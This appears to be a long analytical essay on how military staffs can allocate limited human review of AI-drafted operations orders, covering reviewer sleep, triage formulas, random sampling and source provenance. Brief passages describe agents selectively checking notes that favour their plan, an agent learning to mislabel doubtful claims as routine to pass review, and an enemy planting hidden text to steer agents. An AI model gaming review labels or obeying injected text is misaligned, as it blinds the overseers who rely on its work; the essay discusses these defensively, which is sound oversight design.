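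Fyle and Nixon's *Operationalizing Sleep Science* describes a ten-day evaluation in which an Army artillery brigade gave wearable trackers to 40 soldiers. The soldiers averaged a sleep debt of 5.7 hours, but individual debts ranged from zero to nearly 17, and the night shift accounted for a substantial share of the total. The brigade loaded the data into Maven and showed it at the commander's regular update briefing. A staff that did the same could see when the only officer available to check the bridging annex had hardly slept.

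### Shifts and fresh reviewers

A few rested officers can check more than a larger group that hasn't slept. If the six reviewers slowed down as much as the students did after two nights awake, they would trace about 31 claims in an hour, while two rested officers would trace 40. If the two needed 20 minutes to catch up on what had changed overnight, they would trace only about 27, so a short, clear handover is worth preparing. The rested officers would probably also be better at thinking of problems the draft leaves out.

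This favors letting some reviewers sleep while others work, even when the night shift wants more people. Staggering sleep this way is hardest for the smallest teams. A plans cell of nine can run two shifts only if four or five people can do the work of nine, and the one officer who understands bridging can't work both shifts. The smaller staffs that some reformers want would have this problem more often.

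Military guidance includes sensible advice on schedules. HPRC, a military health resource, recommends long-term shifts over constant rotation, and extra sleep before and after night operations. SOFREP, a military news site, lists recommendations for eight-hour shifts where possible, and for moving people from day to evening to night when they must change shifts. It also suggests caffeinated gum after a nap. These measures are meant to keep people alert, but keeping people alert does not prove that they catch more errors.

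Where people sleep also matters. Commanders told Army researchers that they had napped for four hours and woken feeling no better, and often they had slept in a corner of the command post. Belenky and colleagues suspect that the noise kept interrupting their sleep without fully waking them. In a laboratory study they cite, sounds every two or three minutes ruined the benefit of a night's sleep even when the sleepers didn't move. But people can sleep badly in quiet places too. Three men in one of the artillery teams slept very poorly before their second 38 hours, despite having a dormitory and plenty of time.

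The XVIII Airborne Corps now requires sleep time for soldiers on its round-the-clock duty desks, according to the public radio station WFAE (2024). The same rule would be useful for anyone who has to approve an annex.

Staffs can also choose when to review. People perform worst between about 0200 and 0600, but an agent can draft at any hour. If the operation allows it, a staff can have the draft ready for rested officers at 0700 instead of tired ones at 0300. Checks that have to happen at night should not depend on one person working alone. No one asked the men who skipped the artillery updates to account for their work, but a second officer could ask at a set time which claims the first has traced.

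An officer who goes to bed also has to say what is worth waking her for. In *Saber Junction 25* (Neal, 2026), a regimental commander describes lying down after 36 hours of preparing a defense, having told his staff to wake him before they had to decide whether to commit the counterattack force. He woke to gunfire and found that they had committed it 30 minutes before he reached the operations center. The enemy was already behind his lines. He blames the signs his staff were watching for, which did not show them in time that the decision was near. A reviewer's instructions need to be specific, such as to wake her if an agent's update changes when the bridge opens or the last vehicle arrives, but not if it corrects the spelling of a village.

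## How can limited review time be aimed at the claims that matter most?

Before a review starts, a staff can rank all the claims in a military order by how much an error in each would matter, so that reviewers use their time where it prevents the most harm. An officer already ranks some claims this way when she tells the night shift which changes are worth waking her for.

### A rule for ranking claims

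Consequence-weighted triage means ordering claims for review by how likely they are to be wrong and how much harm an error would do. The full rule also allows for how well a check works and how long it takes:

priority = (chance of error × harm if wrong × chance a check finds it) / minutes to check

Reviewers start with the highest priority and work down the list until time runs out. The part in brackets is the harm a check is expected to prevent, so checking the claims at the top gives the most protection per minute. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses nearly the same formula for AI-written answers, but its third term is how easily someone can correct the error. They point out that the ranking is an approximation when checks take different lengths of time, because a long check may not fit into the time left.

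The table applies the rule to five claims in the river-crossing order. The values are invented, and the harm scale is arbitrary, with a misspelled village name counting as 1.

| Claim | Chance of error | Harm if wrong | Chance a check finds it | Minutes to check | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole battalion at the crossing by 0330 | 5% | 100 | 80% | 3 | 1.33 |
| Boundary between two battalions | 1% | 300 | 90% | 3 | 0.90 |
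| One enemy battalion on the far bank | 30% | 100 | 30% | 60 | 0.15 |
| Fuel needed on the third day | 4% | 10 | 80% | 3 | 0.11 |
| Spelling of a village | 3% | 1 | 95% | 0.5 | 0.06 |

The arrival time ranks first because the agent is more likely to get it wrong than the boundary, although a wrong boundary would do three times the harm. The claim about the enemy is the most doubtful of the five, but it ranks well below the boundary because an hour of checking would catch an error in it less than a third of the time. Since the claim could still be wrong, the staff should address the doubt in another way, such as wargaming the crossing against two enemy battalions.

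A staff can use a record of past mistakes, sorted by kind of claim, to estimate how likely a new claim is to be wrong. Richard and colleagues recommend recording when operators reject an agent's recommendation and why. That would be a good start, though it would miss the errors that nobody caught. Until it has such a record, a staff can use rough signs, such as whether the agent calculated a figure or copied it.

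The commander and section chiefs have to judge how much harm an error in a claim could cause, preferably before the operation. They should count only the harm that later checks are unlikely to prevent. A battalion commander may well notice a wrong arrival time at the backbrief, but a wrong fuel figure for the third day could be missed if nobody rehearses that part of the plan.

Tests with planted errors can show how often a check finds each kind of mistake. Timing reviewers at work can show how many minutes each check takes, including the time they spend finding the source.

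A staff could agree on values for a dozen or so kinds of claim and have ordinary software apply them to each draft, since no staff will estimate four numbers for each of 600 claims.

### The 600-claim order again

In the earlier example, six reviewers with an hour each could make 120 checks on an order containing 12 errors, and each check had an 80 percent chance of exposing an error. Suppose that 60 of the 600 claims are high-consequence and contain their proportional share of the errors, 1.2 on average. The reviewers could use their 120 checks in several ways:

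| Use of the 120 checks | High-consequence errors left | Errors caught in total |
|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly over the order | 1.0 | 1.9 |
| Check the 60 once and spend the rest on routine claims | 0.24 | 1.9 |
| Check the 60 twice | 0.05 | 1.15 |

Two checks both miss an error 4 percent of the time (0.2 × 0.2), which leaves about 0.05 of the 1.2 high-consequence errors per order, or about one in every 20 orders. Review spread evenly across all claims would leave an average of one in every order. But reviewers who focus on high-consequence claims catch fewer errors overall, so subordinate units receive more misspellings and wrong fuel figures.

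Checking the 60 high-consequence claims once does not reduce the total number of errors caught. A second check finds only a fifth as many errors as the first, so it is better than checking unchecked routine claims only if a high-consequence error does more than five times as much harm as a routine one. That is probably true of a boundary and a village name, but a staff might reasonably stop at one check for less serious claims.

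This result depends on correct labels. Suppose the staff mislabels 15 of the 60 important claims as routine, and labels 15 routine claims as important instead. Nobody checks the 15 mislabeled as routine, which contain 0.3 errors on average. Adding the errors that survive two checks in the other 45 important claims brings the total to about 0.34. That is seven times as many as with correct labels, but still only a third as many as under even review.

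The calculation also assumes that the two checks are independent, meaning that the second reviewer is as likely to catch an error the first missed as any other error. Hospitals have trouble achieving this when two nurses check a drug. *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a review of research, cites observations in which nurses made more than 90 percent of the required double checks, but only about 1 percent were fully independent. In most of the others, the first nurse's information or behavior influenced the second nurse, and these checks did not significantly reduce errors.

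If the second check of an order adds nothing, 0.24 errors remain and three hours of review are wasted. The second reviewer should therefore check the source without seeing the first reviewer's result. Two officers can still overlook the same thing, such as the length of the column, so pairing an engineer with a movement planner would help.

### Which claims in an order come first

Boundaries and fire-control measures set where units may move and shoot. If a boundary is in the wrong place, one battalion can enter an area where another is free to fire, and the mistake may go unnoticed until the battalion is already there. The inverted phase lines that section chiefs caught at Fort Polk belong in this group.

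No-strike entries identify places the force must not attack, such as hospitals. A reviewer has to check the grid reference of each one, but the agent may also have left an entry out. Checking only the entries in the draft would not reveal the omission, so she should start from the official list and look for each place in the draft order.

The third group is timings that link units. When a time affects only one battalion, that battalion can often adjust it without harming others. But the 0330 arrival also determines when the engineers open the bridge, and perhaps when the artillery starts firing smoke, so a mistake in it affects units that had no part in making it.

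Reviewers should give the same attention to assumptions on which the plan depends. If 40 arrival times are calculated from a night speed of 20 kilometers an hour, one phone call to a unit that has driven the road can catch an error that would affect all 40. When reviewers estimate the harm a wrong assumption could cause, they should therefore include the harm from every claim that relies on it.

Reviewers can usually leave background paragraphs, place-name spellings and most administrative details for later. But the same kind of claim can be routine in one operation and critical in another. A fuel figure matters far more when a brigade has only enough fuel for one more day than when a battalion is driving 30 kilometers to a river.

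### Why some checks should be random

If reviewers check only the claims at the top of the list, they learn nothing about the other 540. The agent could start getting supply figures wrong after an update, and the staff would keep ranking those figures as safe.

PCAOB's *AS 1105*, a standard for audits of US public companies, allows an auditor to test every item, pick specific items, take a sample or combine these methods. The auditor can pick items that are large, suspicious or of a kind that has been wrong before, but cannot project those results to the rest of the accounts. A military staff could combine methods by checking all 60 high-consequence claims and sampling the others.

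Suppose one of the six reviewers spends her hour tracing 20 routine claims chosen at random. The other five can check all 60 high-consequence claims once and 40 of them twice, which leaves an average of 0.11 high-consequence errors instead of 0.05. She will usually find no errors in one day's sample, so it reveals little about the error rate. After 30 such samples, she would have traced 600 claims and found about ten errors. Allowing for those she missed, the staff could then estimate that the true error rate among routine claims was probably between 1 and 4 percent.

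Random checks also expose labeling mistakes. If 15 of the 540 claims labeled routine are actually high-consequence, a random sample of 20 has a 43 percent chance of including at least one. If the staff repeats the same mistake every day, a week of daily samples will almost certainly reveal it, provided the reviewer checks whether each sampled claim belongs on the routine list.

PCAOB's *AS 2315* warns that an auditor can examine every item and still miss an error. It gives the example of unrecorded debts, which an auditor cannot find by confirming the recorded ones. Similarly, checking a sample of the claims in an order will not reveal a missing risk assessment.

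Safety inspectors also combine targeting with random checks. OSHA's *Site-Specific Targeting (SST)* (2025) sets out how the US workplace safety agency chooses sites to inspect. The agency targets workplaces with high or rising injury rates, but it also draws a random sample of those reporting low rates to check whether the reports are accurate. It draws another random sample from employers that sent no data, so that not reporting isn't a way to avoid inspection. A staff could likewise check a random sample of the claims for which an agent gives no source.

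From April 2023 to December 2024, the program led to 652 inspections. They found more violations per inspection than OSHA's other planned inspections outside construction, but about the same number of serious ones. OSHA considers this evidence that the program works. The result also suggests that a good predictor of errors in general may be a poor predictor of dangerous ones, which is why the triage rule has a separate term for harm.

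### Medical evidence on targeted checking

The best test of assigning reviewers according to risk comes from breast cancer screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read each mammogram. In the MASAI trial, software scored each mammogram for risk. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that one radiologist then read those with low or intermediate scores, and two read those with high scores. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about 90 percent of the mammograms went to a single reader.

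In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) compare nearly 106,000 women randomly assigned to this system or to ordinary double reading. They counted the cancers that came to light within two years of a clear screening, a rough measure of what the radiologists missed. There were 1.55 of these per 1,000 women with the software and 1.76 without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Screening caught 80.5 percent of cancers with the software and 73.8 percent without it, and false alarms were equally rare. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that the system reduced reading work by 44 percent.

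This is strong evidence that reviewers can find at least as much with less checking if it is better directed. But the software also helped radiologists find suspicious areas, so we can't tell from the trial how much of the result came from triage and how much from that help. Every mammogram also had at least one human reader, whereas the staff in the example leaves 540 claims with no reader. A staff could come closer to the Swedish system by having one officer read the whole order for sense while the others trace the high-consequence claims.

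A survey of 89 Italian neonatal units offers evidence against targeted checks. *Medical error in neonatal units* found that units where a second nurse checked the preparation of only high-alert drugs had six times the odds of reporting at least five errors a year, compared with units that double-checked every drug. Staff may take less care with drugs that are not on the high-alert list. However, units with no double check did not do clearly worse than those that checked everything, which would be odd if leaving ordinary drugs unchecked were the main cause. Units with many errors may have introduced targeted checks in response.

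### Referring uncertain cases to people

Machine-learning researchers have studied a related problem called "learning to defer", in which a system either answers a case itself or passes it to a human expert. Early versions applied a fixed penalty for using the expert's time. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) makes the penalty depend on how busy the experts are, because a referred case delays the others in the queue. A doubtful fuel figure may therefore be worth a staff officer's time when few changes are waiting, but not when there are 20. In such systems, the software gets feedback on its accuracy only from the cases that people review, which is another reason to send them a few it rates as safe.

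Events other than an agent's uncertainty can also trigger human review. *Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) describes three triggers: a checkpoint that people set in advance, a request from the agent, and an intervention by the program that coordinates the agents. In the paper's prototype, a supply-chain task paused for human review about nine times per run and an emergency-response task about four times. A script approved every request, so the prototype shows that software can pause in the right places, but it did not test how well people would review the work.

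Targeting helps more when the cases are more unequal. *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (2026) tested a method that uses each human check to estimate where the next would be most useful. Compared with spreading checks evenly, it needed up to 22.7 percent fewer checks for the same accuracy on artificial data, but only 4.5 percent fewer on a real survey. In a six-hour review, reductions of that size would save about 80 minutes or 16 minutes. The method aimed to produce accurate estimates rather than prevent harm. A military staff should gain more from targeting because the claims in an order differ so much in their consequences.

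Park and colleagues tested their own rule on 720 answers about financial tables and scientific claims, half of them wrong, with enough time to review a fifth of the answers. Ranking by risk alone and ranking by the full formula selected almost the same number of wrong answers. But about 102 of the wrong answers selected by the full formula could be corrected from the available evidence, compared with 43 of those selected by risk alone.

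Despite this improvement, the share of errors left unreviewed rose from 55 to 67 percent when the researchers weighted errors by severity. The full formula never selected for review an answer that had overstated the scope of a finding. It favored wrong numbers, which are easy to fix, over wrong conclusions, which matter more. No people reviewed the answers, and the researchers set the severity and ease of correction for each type of error.

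The triage rule could have the same effect on an order, because its third term raises the priority of errors that are easy to find. Reviewers would check movement times every day and never get to the assessment of the enemy. A commander can prevent this by reserving, say, one of the six hours for the judgement that matters most, whatever its priority score.

### Harm that lies between claims

Claims that are harmless individually can be dangerous in combination. Richard and colleagues imagine separate agents planning supply, strikes and reconnaissance. Each plan is valid on its own, but the three plans are based on different timelines and positions for the same force. Similarly, Luo and Leon-Garcia argue that reading a database and sending a message may each be acceptable, but sending a message after reading the database can leak secrets.

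A staff cannot check every combination of claims, since 600 claims form nearly 180,000 pairs. Only a small number of those pairs connect two units at the same place and time. The staff can write the important links as separate claims, such as "the movement annex and the engineer annex use the same time for the last vehicle", and rank them with the rest. It still needs wargames and rehearsals for the links nobody thinks of.

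### Who assigns the labels

If the agent that writes an order also decides which claims are high-consequence, it controls what the reviewers see. *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (2026) describes an experiment by Nakayashiki in which agents could verify only some of their stored notes. The agents concentrated on notes that supported their existing plan. They checked a note much less often when it stated a constraint relevant to the decision than when the constraint had been removed. An agent planning a crossing might similarly send reviewers the figures behind its chosen site and overlook a bridge weight limit that had since changed.

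Those agents were choosing their own checks, so the evidence is indirect. An agent could also learn to label doubtful claims as routine. If an officer adjusts the agent until her chief stops sending drafts back, mislabeling those claims would work as well as getting them right.

The people responsible for the order should write the labeling rules for each kind of claim, and separate software should apply them. An agent could still give warnings by raising a claim's priority, but it should never be allowed to lower it. It should also have no way to know which routine claims will be in the random sample.

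### How far to trust an agent's confidence

An agent's own confidence can be used to estimate the chance of error only if it is well calibrated, meaning that claims given 90 percent confidence are right 90 percent of the time. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) reports that 11 models tested on six sets of questions were, on average, 88 percent confident and 79 percent correct.

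The gap between estimated and actual success was widest on hard questions. When the models had to guess a person's age at death to within a year, they estimated a 34 percent chance of success, but the actual chance was about 10 percent. On easy questions, their estimates were often too low. A staff that relied on such figures would spend too much time on easy claims and too little on hard ones.

The models tested date from 2025 or earlier. Those that reasoned before answering did much better on the age question, with a typical gap of about 4 percentage points, compared with 15 for the others. Confidence also rose with accuracy, so it can help to rank claims even when the percentages are wrong. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about agents. A staff can correct the percentages with its random sample. If claims that the agent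 marks as 95 percent certain are right 85 percent of the time, the staff should use 85 percent.

Ranking can fail too, because the same score may mean different things for different kinds of claim. Yang (2026), in *Heteroskedastic Signals in Budgeted LLM Verification*, used models' uncertainty to decide which answers to verify. For one model, the score was almost useless on the programming tasks that took the most work to check, where 71 percent of its answers were wrong. Grouping tasks by the work needed to check them and giving each group its own threshold, instead of ranking all answers together, raised the share of checks that found an error by up to 17 percentage points on programming tasks. In one test on mathematics problems, however, it lowered the share by 20 points. Yang recommends comparing the two methods on a trial batch first. A staff could use old orders to find out whether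 to rank movement times and fuel figures together or separately.

Information inside a model may be a better guide to its accuracy than the confidence it states. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models contain well-calibrated information about their own accuracy that is almost unrelated to their stated confidence. Using it requires access to a model's internal workings, which a headquarters is unlikely to have unless the supplier provides it. In the meantime, reviewers can apply the triage rule by using a record of past errors in place of a confidence score.

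### An enemy who knows what goes unchecked

An enemy who learned which claims a staff never traces to their sources could plant false information in those claims. The enemy could do this through the AI agents, since text hidden in a document or message can influence what an agent does.

Random sampling is only a partial defense because it protects better against widespread tampering than against a single well-chosen falsehood. If reviewers trace 20 of 540 routine claims, they have about a 4 percent chance of catching one planted falsehood. If the enemy corrupts 30 claims, the chance of catching at least one rises to about 69 percent.

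The labels limit what such a lie can achieve, because the staff leaves unchecked only the claims where it thinks an error would do little harm. An enemy would need to find a claim with the wrong label or a harmful combination of routine ones. The staff should keep its labeling rules secret and change them from time to time. Spreading review evenly leaves no predictable gap, but in the example any given boundary goes untraced 80 percent of the time.

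### Military proposals

No armed force appears to have published a tool that ranks a military order's individual claims for human review. The nearest proposals apply to whole documents or actions. The Fort Polk captains propose requiring human validation of certain products, which would prioritize review by type of document. Richard and colleagues suggest that an agent's high-consequence actions should pass formal or semi-formal rules before they take effect. They also argue that human oversight is meaningful only when a system makes "risky moments" clear and gives people a manageable amount to review.

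A headquarters could try the triage rule without new software. An experienced officer who took five seconds per claim could label all 600 in 50 minutes, the time reviewers need for about 17 of their 120 checks. With the other 103, they could check all 60 high-consequence claims once and 43 of them a second time. If the officer's labels were right, about 0.1 high-consequence errors would remain, compared with 1.0 if the staff skipped the labeling and spread all 120 checks evenly.

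## What makes a claim in a plan quick to check?

The triage rule divides the harm a check prevents by the minutes it takes, so a staff benefits from shortening checks as well as choosing them well. Reviewers spend many of those minutes finding where a claim came from. An agent can save them that time by recording the source of each claim as it drafts.

Provenance is a record of the source, calculation or assumption a claim came from. Claim-level provenance gives each statement its own record, whereas many documents only list their sources at the end. The record contains the source passage, the calculation, or a label marking the statement as an assumption. It also includes a date and the event that would make the claim invalid.

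### One paragraph, before and after

An order for the river crossing might include this paragraph:

> The 2nd Battalion, with 100 vehicles, leaves its assembly area at 0200 and drives 30 kilometers to the crossing site at an average of 20 kilometers an hour. The whole battalion is at the site by 0330, when the engineers open the bridge.

The paragraph contains five claims that could be false, not counting the 0200 departure, which is an instruction. If each claim takes three minutes to trace, a reviewer needs 15 minutes for all five. The table shows the same claims after annotation. Its sources and checking times are invented.

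| Claim | Annotation | Invalid if | Minutes before | Minutes after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The battalion has 100 vehicles | Source: battalion vehicle report, 1800, 3 May, line 4 | A newer report arrives | 3 | 0.5 |
| The route is 30 km long | Source: route overlay, version 2, 3 May | The route changes | 3 | 0.5 |
| The battalion averages 20 km/h | Assumption, 3 May: no report of anyone driving this road at night | It rains, or a unit on the road reports a lower speed | 3 | 0.5 |
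| The whole battalion is there by 0330 | Calculation, 3 May: 0200 + (30 km ÷ 20 km/h) = 0330 | The departure time, route or speed changes | 3 | 1 |
| The bridge opens at 0330 | Source: engineer annex, version 3, 2200, 3 May | The engineers issue version 4 | 3 | 0.5 |
| Total | | | 15 | 3 |

The annotations save 12 minutes of searching, but they don't shorten the work that follows. If the reviewer then phones a unit that has used the road, the ten-minute call brings the total to 25 minutes without the annotations and 13 minutes with them.

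A reviewer can also spot the missing 15 minutes in the fourth row, because the calculation there leaves out the 100 vehicles. In the original paragraph, the reviewer would have seen only a plausible time.

The "invalid if" column saves time later. When the engineers issue version 4 of their annex, the staff need to recheck only the claims in the order that depend on version 3.

If tracing five claims takes three minutes, the six reviewers in the earlier example could trace all 600 claims in their hour. That is a best case, and researchers have measured much smaller time savings.

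### Existing rules on sources

Army planners already separate facts from assumptions and try to replace the assumptions with facts as they plan. But calling something a fact doesn't show a reviewer where to look it up. ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products* (Intelligence Community Directive 206) gives US intelligence agencies more detailed rules for citing sources.

Under the directive, an analyst adds a numbered endnote whenever a judgement, an estimate or a confidence level depends on a source. The endnote identifies who produced the information and gives its date, any page number and an identifier that lets a reader find the document. It should cite the most original usable source, not a later report that repeats it. If a reader who opened the source would not see why it was relevant, the analyst has to explain its relevance.

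Analysts also describe a source's quality, including its age and the possibility of deception, where it affects a judgement. Age matters a lot for enemy positions, since a report published this morning may describe a photograph taken last week.

The directive covers designated intelligence products, not operations orders, and it has no rule about showing calculations. In urgent cases, including "time-sensitive or unit-level military operations", it lets an agency issue a product without full sourcing if the agency reissues it with the sources within 30 days. By then, the battalion would have crossed the river weeks earlier. The exception is reasonable when people have to write endnotes by hand, but a headquarters whose agent records its sources while drafting has less need for it.

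ODNI's *Intelligence Community Directives* lists a supplementary standard for open sources. According to Pangea Research, a private website, that standard also covers how analysts document their use of AI tools.

### Evidence works better than explanation

An agent could also explain why it thinks a claim is right. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation helps people make decisions only to the extent that it lets them verify the AI's answer. In the paper's example, if an AI says only that a maze has a way out, a person has to solve the maze to check, but if it draws the path, the person can follow the line and see whether it crosses a wall.

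Fok and Weld list 29 earlier experiments. In the five where the explanation let people verify the answer, people working with the AI did better than people alone or the AI alone. In the other 24, the explanations produced no clear benefit of this kind. Fok and Weld sorted the experiments themselves after the results were public, so this pattern supports their argument but doesn't test it.

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2022) describes an experiment with mazes. On large mazes, people accepted fewer of the AI's wrong answers when they saw its path drawn on the maze. People who got the same path as a written list of turns did no better than people who got no explanation. On small mazes, which people could easily solve themselves, the drawn path made no difference.

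The written list contained all the necessary information but took too much effort to use. An officer who has to match endnotes at the back of an annex to times in a table has a similar problem, so the evidence should appear next to the claim.

AI-written explanations can do harm because they are arguments for an answer. In the experiment by Irons and colleagues, 70 percent of the answers were right. People who saw an AI's explanation accepted 86.5 percent of all answers, while people who saw three passages from the article accepted 64.7 percent. The researchers had told the AI to justify each answer, which made the explanations a hard test.

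An earlier experiment, described in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), had a similar result. When ChatGPT's explanation of a claim was wrong, people judged the claim correctly 35 percent of the time, compared with 49 percent with no help and 54 percent with retrieved passages.

### How much source links help

The strongest evidence for source links comes from a small experiment with medical records. In *Traceable Text*, Kambhamettu, Flores and Head (2024) gave twenty people AI-written summaries of doctors' notes alongside the notes. When a reader pointed at a phrase in a linked summary, the matching passage in the note was highlighted. Each person answered questions both with and without the links. In the first part, the summaries contained real GPT-4 errors, and the questions were hard to answer without noticing the errors.

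People answered 70 percent of these questions correctly with the links, taking an average of 1.8 minutes, and 12.5 percent without them, taking an average of 2.9 minutes. They were about equally confident in both cases, so they apparently didn't notice how badly they were doing without the links. When the summaries were correct, accuracy was 90 percent with links and 75 percent without, a difference that could be due to chance.

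The notes were only about 300 words long, and each was already on the screen. An order draws on many documents, so finding the right one takes longer and a link should save more time. But the questions also directed readers to the errors, and a reviewer of an order doesn't get that help.

Links can also make people less careful. *HoT* (2025) tested highlights that marked the facts used in answers to mathematics and reading questions. The study's 63 students took an average of 47 seconds to judge a highlighted answer, about 15 seconds less than for a plain one. Highlights helped them recognize right answers but made them worse at recognizing wrong ones, which they identified only 55 percent of the time.

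The two experiments' results may differ because the errors were in different places. In the medical summaries, the link often led to a passage that contradicted the claim. In a mathematics problem, every highlighted fact can be correct while the reasoning is wrong, and the highlights make a bad answer look well supported. The 0330 arrival is the second kind of error, because the distance has a good source and the speed may be right. Links to the sources for the distance and speed would reassure a reviewer unless she also saw the calculation.

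The time savings in these experiments are fairly consistent, ranging from about 20 percent to just under 40 percent. In *Towards Verifiable Text Generation with Symbolic References* (2023), which linked parts of a text to the data fields they came from, people took 1.98 minutes to judge an item instead of 2.50. In the experiment by Irons and colleagues, passages cut the average time from 46 seconds to 33. If tracing a claim takes three minutes without links, savings in this range would let the six reviewers trace about 150 to 190 of the 600 claims instead of 120.

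### Citations that nobody opens

People often take a citation as a sign that a statement is accurate. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people asked a chatbot questions and rated how much they trusted its answers. They trusted answers with citations more, even when the researchers had taken the citations at random from other people's questions. Five citations raised trust no more than one did.

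People checked a citation in only 193 (9.8 percent) of the 1,976 answers that had citations. The researchers measured checking by mouse activity, and pointing at a citation was enough to display its web address, so people may have read the sources even less often. Participants had little at stake, so an officer who has to answer for an order should check more often.

People say they are more careful than this. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 38 percent of participants said they always verified a language model's output, and 11 percent said they never did. The two studies involved different people and tasks, but a commander should be wary of reviewers' own accounts of how often they open sources.

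Showing the source passage itself saves reviewers from having to open the source, but it takes up screen space and can make a document harder to use. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that splits an AI's answer and its source papers into separate claims and matches them. The system marks claims in the answer that have no support, and claims in the papers that the answer left out. Marking omissions is valuable because ordinary citations can't reveal them.

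Twenty-six NASA scientists and engineers used the new system to edit AI-written text about Mars missions, and did a similar task with ordinary citations. Their trust in the AI fell from 4.2 to 3.7 on a seven-point scale with the new system, but they changed about as much of the text as before. They also found the system harder to use. More than half mentioned the time limit of about 20 minutes, and one wrote that the limit had made them depend on the AI more. The software was also slow, which left even less time for checking.

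The researchers counted changed words, so their measure can't show whether the edits corrected mistakes. Still, the result suggests that doubt is not enough if a reviewer has no time to act on it. A headquarters could reduce the clutter by showing passages only for the 60 high-consequence claims and hiding the others until someone points at the claims they belong to, though reviewers would probably look at the hidden passages less often.

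### Real sources that don't support the claim

A citation can lead to a real, relevant document that doesn't support the claim. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, tested 14 models on research questions. For the 11 leading commercial models, at least 94 percent of the links worked and at least 80 percent led to relevant pages, but the pages supported the claims only 39 to 77 percent of the time, depending on the model.

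These figures may be too harsh. When several sentences preceded a citation, the researchers tested it against all of them, although the model may have meant it only for the last. An AI judged the results and counted uncertain cases as failures. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites other tests, including one in which 78 to 94 percent of citations supported their claims and another in which the best system scored 65 percent for citation quality.

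All of these systems searched the web, and the models that Onweller and colleagues tested are no longer the newest. An agent that draws on a few hundred military reports may do better or worse. But a working link to a relevant report is weak evidence that a travel time or troop strength is correct.

Searching more made the problem worse. When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on steps, such as searches, from two to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79 to 17 percent for GPT-5.4 and from 80 to 58 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. A staff could therefore give an agent a short list of approved documents for each annex. However, the agent would then miss anything important outside the list, and somebody would have to keep it up to date.

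A staff can also require the agent to quote the exact words it relied on. A reviewer can compare a quotation with a claim in seconds, and software can at least confirm that the words appear in the source. But a quotation can mislead if the next sentence in the source qualifies it. Quotations work best for simple claims. In the experiment by Irons and colleagues, people seemed to do better with the whole article than with three passages when an answer drew on several parts of the article, though that difference could be chance.

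Someone also has to check the links. Medical experts found 129 of the 159 links generated by Kambhamettu and colleagues to be completely correct. They took 10 to 25 minutes to validate a typical 150-word summary and its links. A headquarters that validated every link this way would lose the time it hoped to save.

The AI in that study wrote the summary first and searched for matching passages afterward, so a link showed where a reader could find support but not necessarily what the AI had used. For an order, it would be better to record each source when the agent uses it. If the agent copied the vehicle count from last month's report, a later search might find the same number in yesterday's report and hide that the agent had used old information.

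### Links that disappear between agents

When several agents work in sequence, each can lose some of the sources. A later agent can't restore them if it can't open the original documents, as was the case for the briefing agent in the staff college trial. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) studied three research systems in which some agents search for documents, others write notes on them and a lead agent assembles the report. In the three systems' final reports, the cited sources fully supported only 59, 29 and 7 percent of the claims that needed a citation.

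The researchers then traced where the errors started. In the best system, only 3.8 percent of extracts copied from a single document had problems, usually missing context. Notes that combined several documents had an unsupported claim or a citation mistake in 70.8 percent of the sentences tested. The system that scored 7 percent ran all its agents on one small model, so its low score may be due more to the model than to how the agents shared the work.

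Hirsch and colleagues gave the lead agent the original extracts instead of the notes. On a larger set of questions, this raised the share of claims with full support from 64.5 to 69.7 percent without making the reports worse. Telling the lead agent not to use uncited information worked about as well. Both gains are small enough that chance may explain part of them, and about 30 percent of claims still lacked full support. An agent that follows the instruction will also drop a true warning if an earlier agent lost the citation for it.

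Links can also disappear during revision. *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (2026) found that after one research agent reviewed and revised its own reports, 68 percent of them had no citations left. This is a serious problem for a division that changes its orders every day. A headquarters could store the annotations separately from the text and have software flag any revised claim that has lost its record. It would have to build or buy that software, and reviewers would have to deal with the flags.

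### Assumptions the agent doesn't recognize

In the staff college trial, one agent listed facts and assumptions for the whole mission. The Small Wars Journal article credits AI with revealing hidden assumptions but gives no examples, and nobody counted the assumptions the agent missed.

A staff can treat every claim as an assumption unless it has a source or a calculation, rather than rely on the agent to label its assumptions. Software can apply this rule, much as PaperTrail marks claims that have no match, but it will raise some false alarms. If the software failed to find the source for 5 percent of the 600 claims, it would wrongly label 30 of them as assumptions. At three minutes each, reviewers would need an hour and a half to clear them.

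This rule still wouldn't catch the mistake in the arrival time, because the agent never states that the column has no length. It assumes this by choosing a formula that ignores length. A staff could write its own formula for road movement, with the number of vehicles and the gap between them as required inputs. An agent that left them out would then get no arrival time. Someone has to write and maintain such formulas, and they work only for routine calculations. No formula can have an input for everything an intelligence officer assumed when she concluded that one enemy battalion would defend the far bank.

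### Sources the reviewer can't open

Some of the most important claims about the enemy come from sources the reviewer isn't cleared to see. Directive 206 lets an analyst leave details such as a report's title out of an endnote so that the note isn't classified higher than the text. The note must still let someone with the right access find the source.

Agencies also produce tearlines, which are versions of a report with the most sensitive details removed. ODNI's *Maximizing the Utility of Analytic Products* (2017) requires tearlines to have the lowest classification that still protects the source. A reviewer can check a claim against the tearline, but someone has to write the tearline first, and it may leave out the detail that would have made her doubt the claim.

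Alternatively, an officer with access can check the source and report only whether it supports the claim. This protects the source, but a small headquarters may have just one or two such officers, and every claim sent to them joins a queue. Directive 206 also called for giving readers direct electronic access to cited sources according to their credentials. That would save time only for officers who already have clearance.

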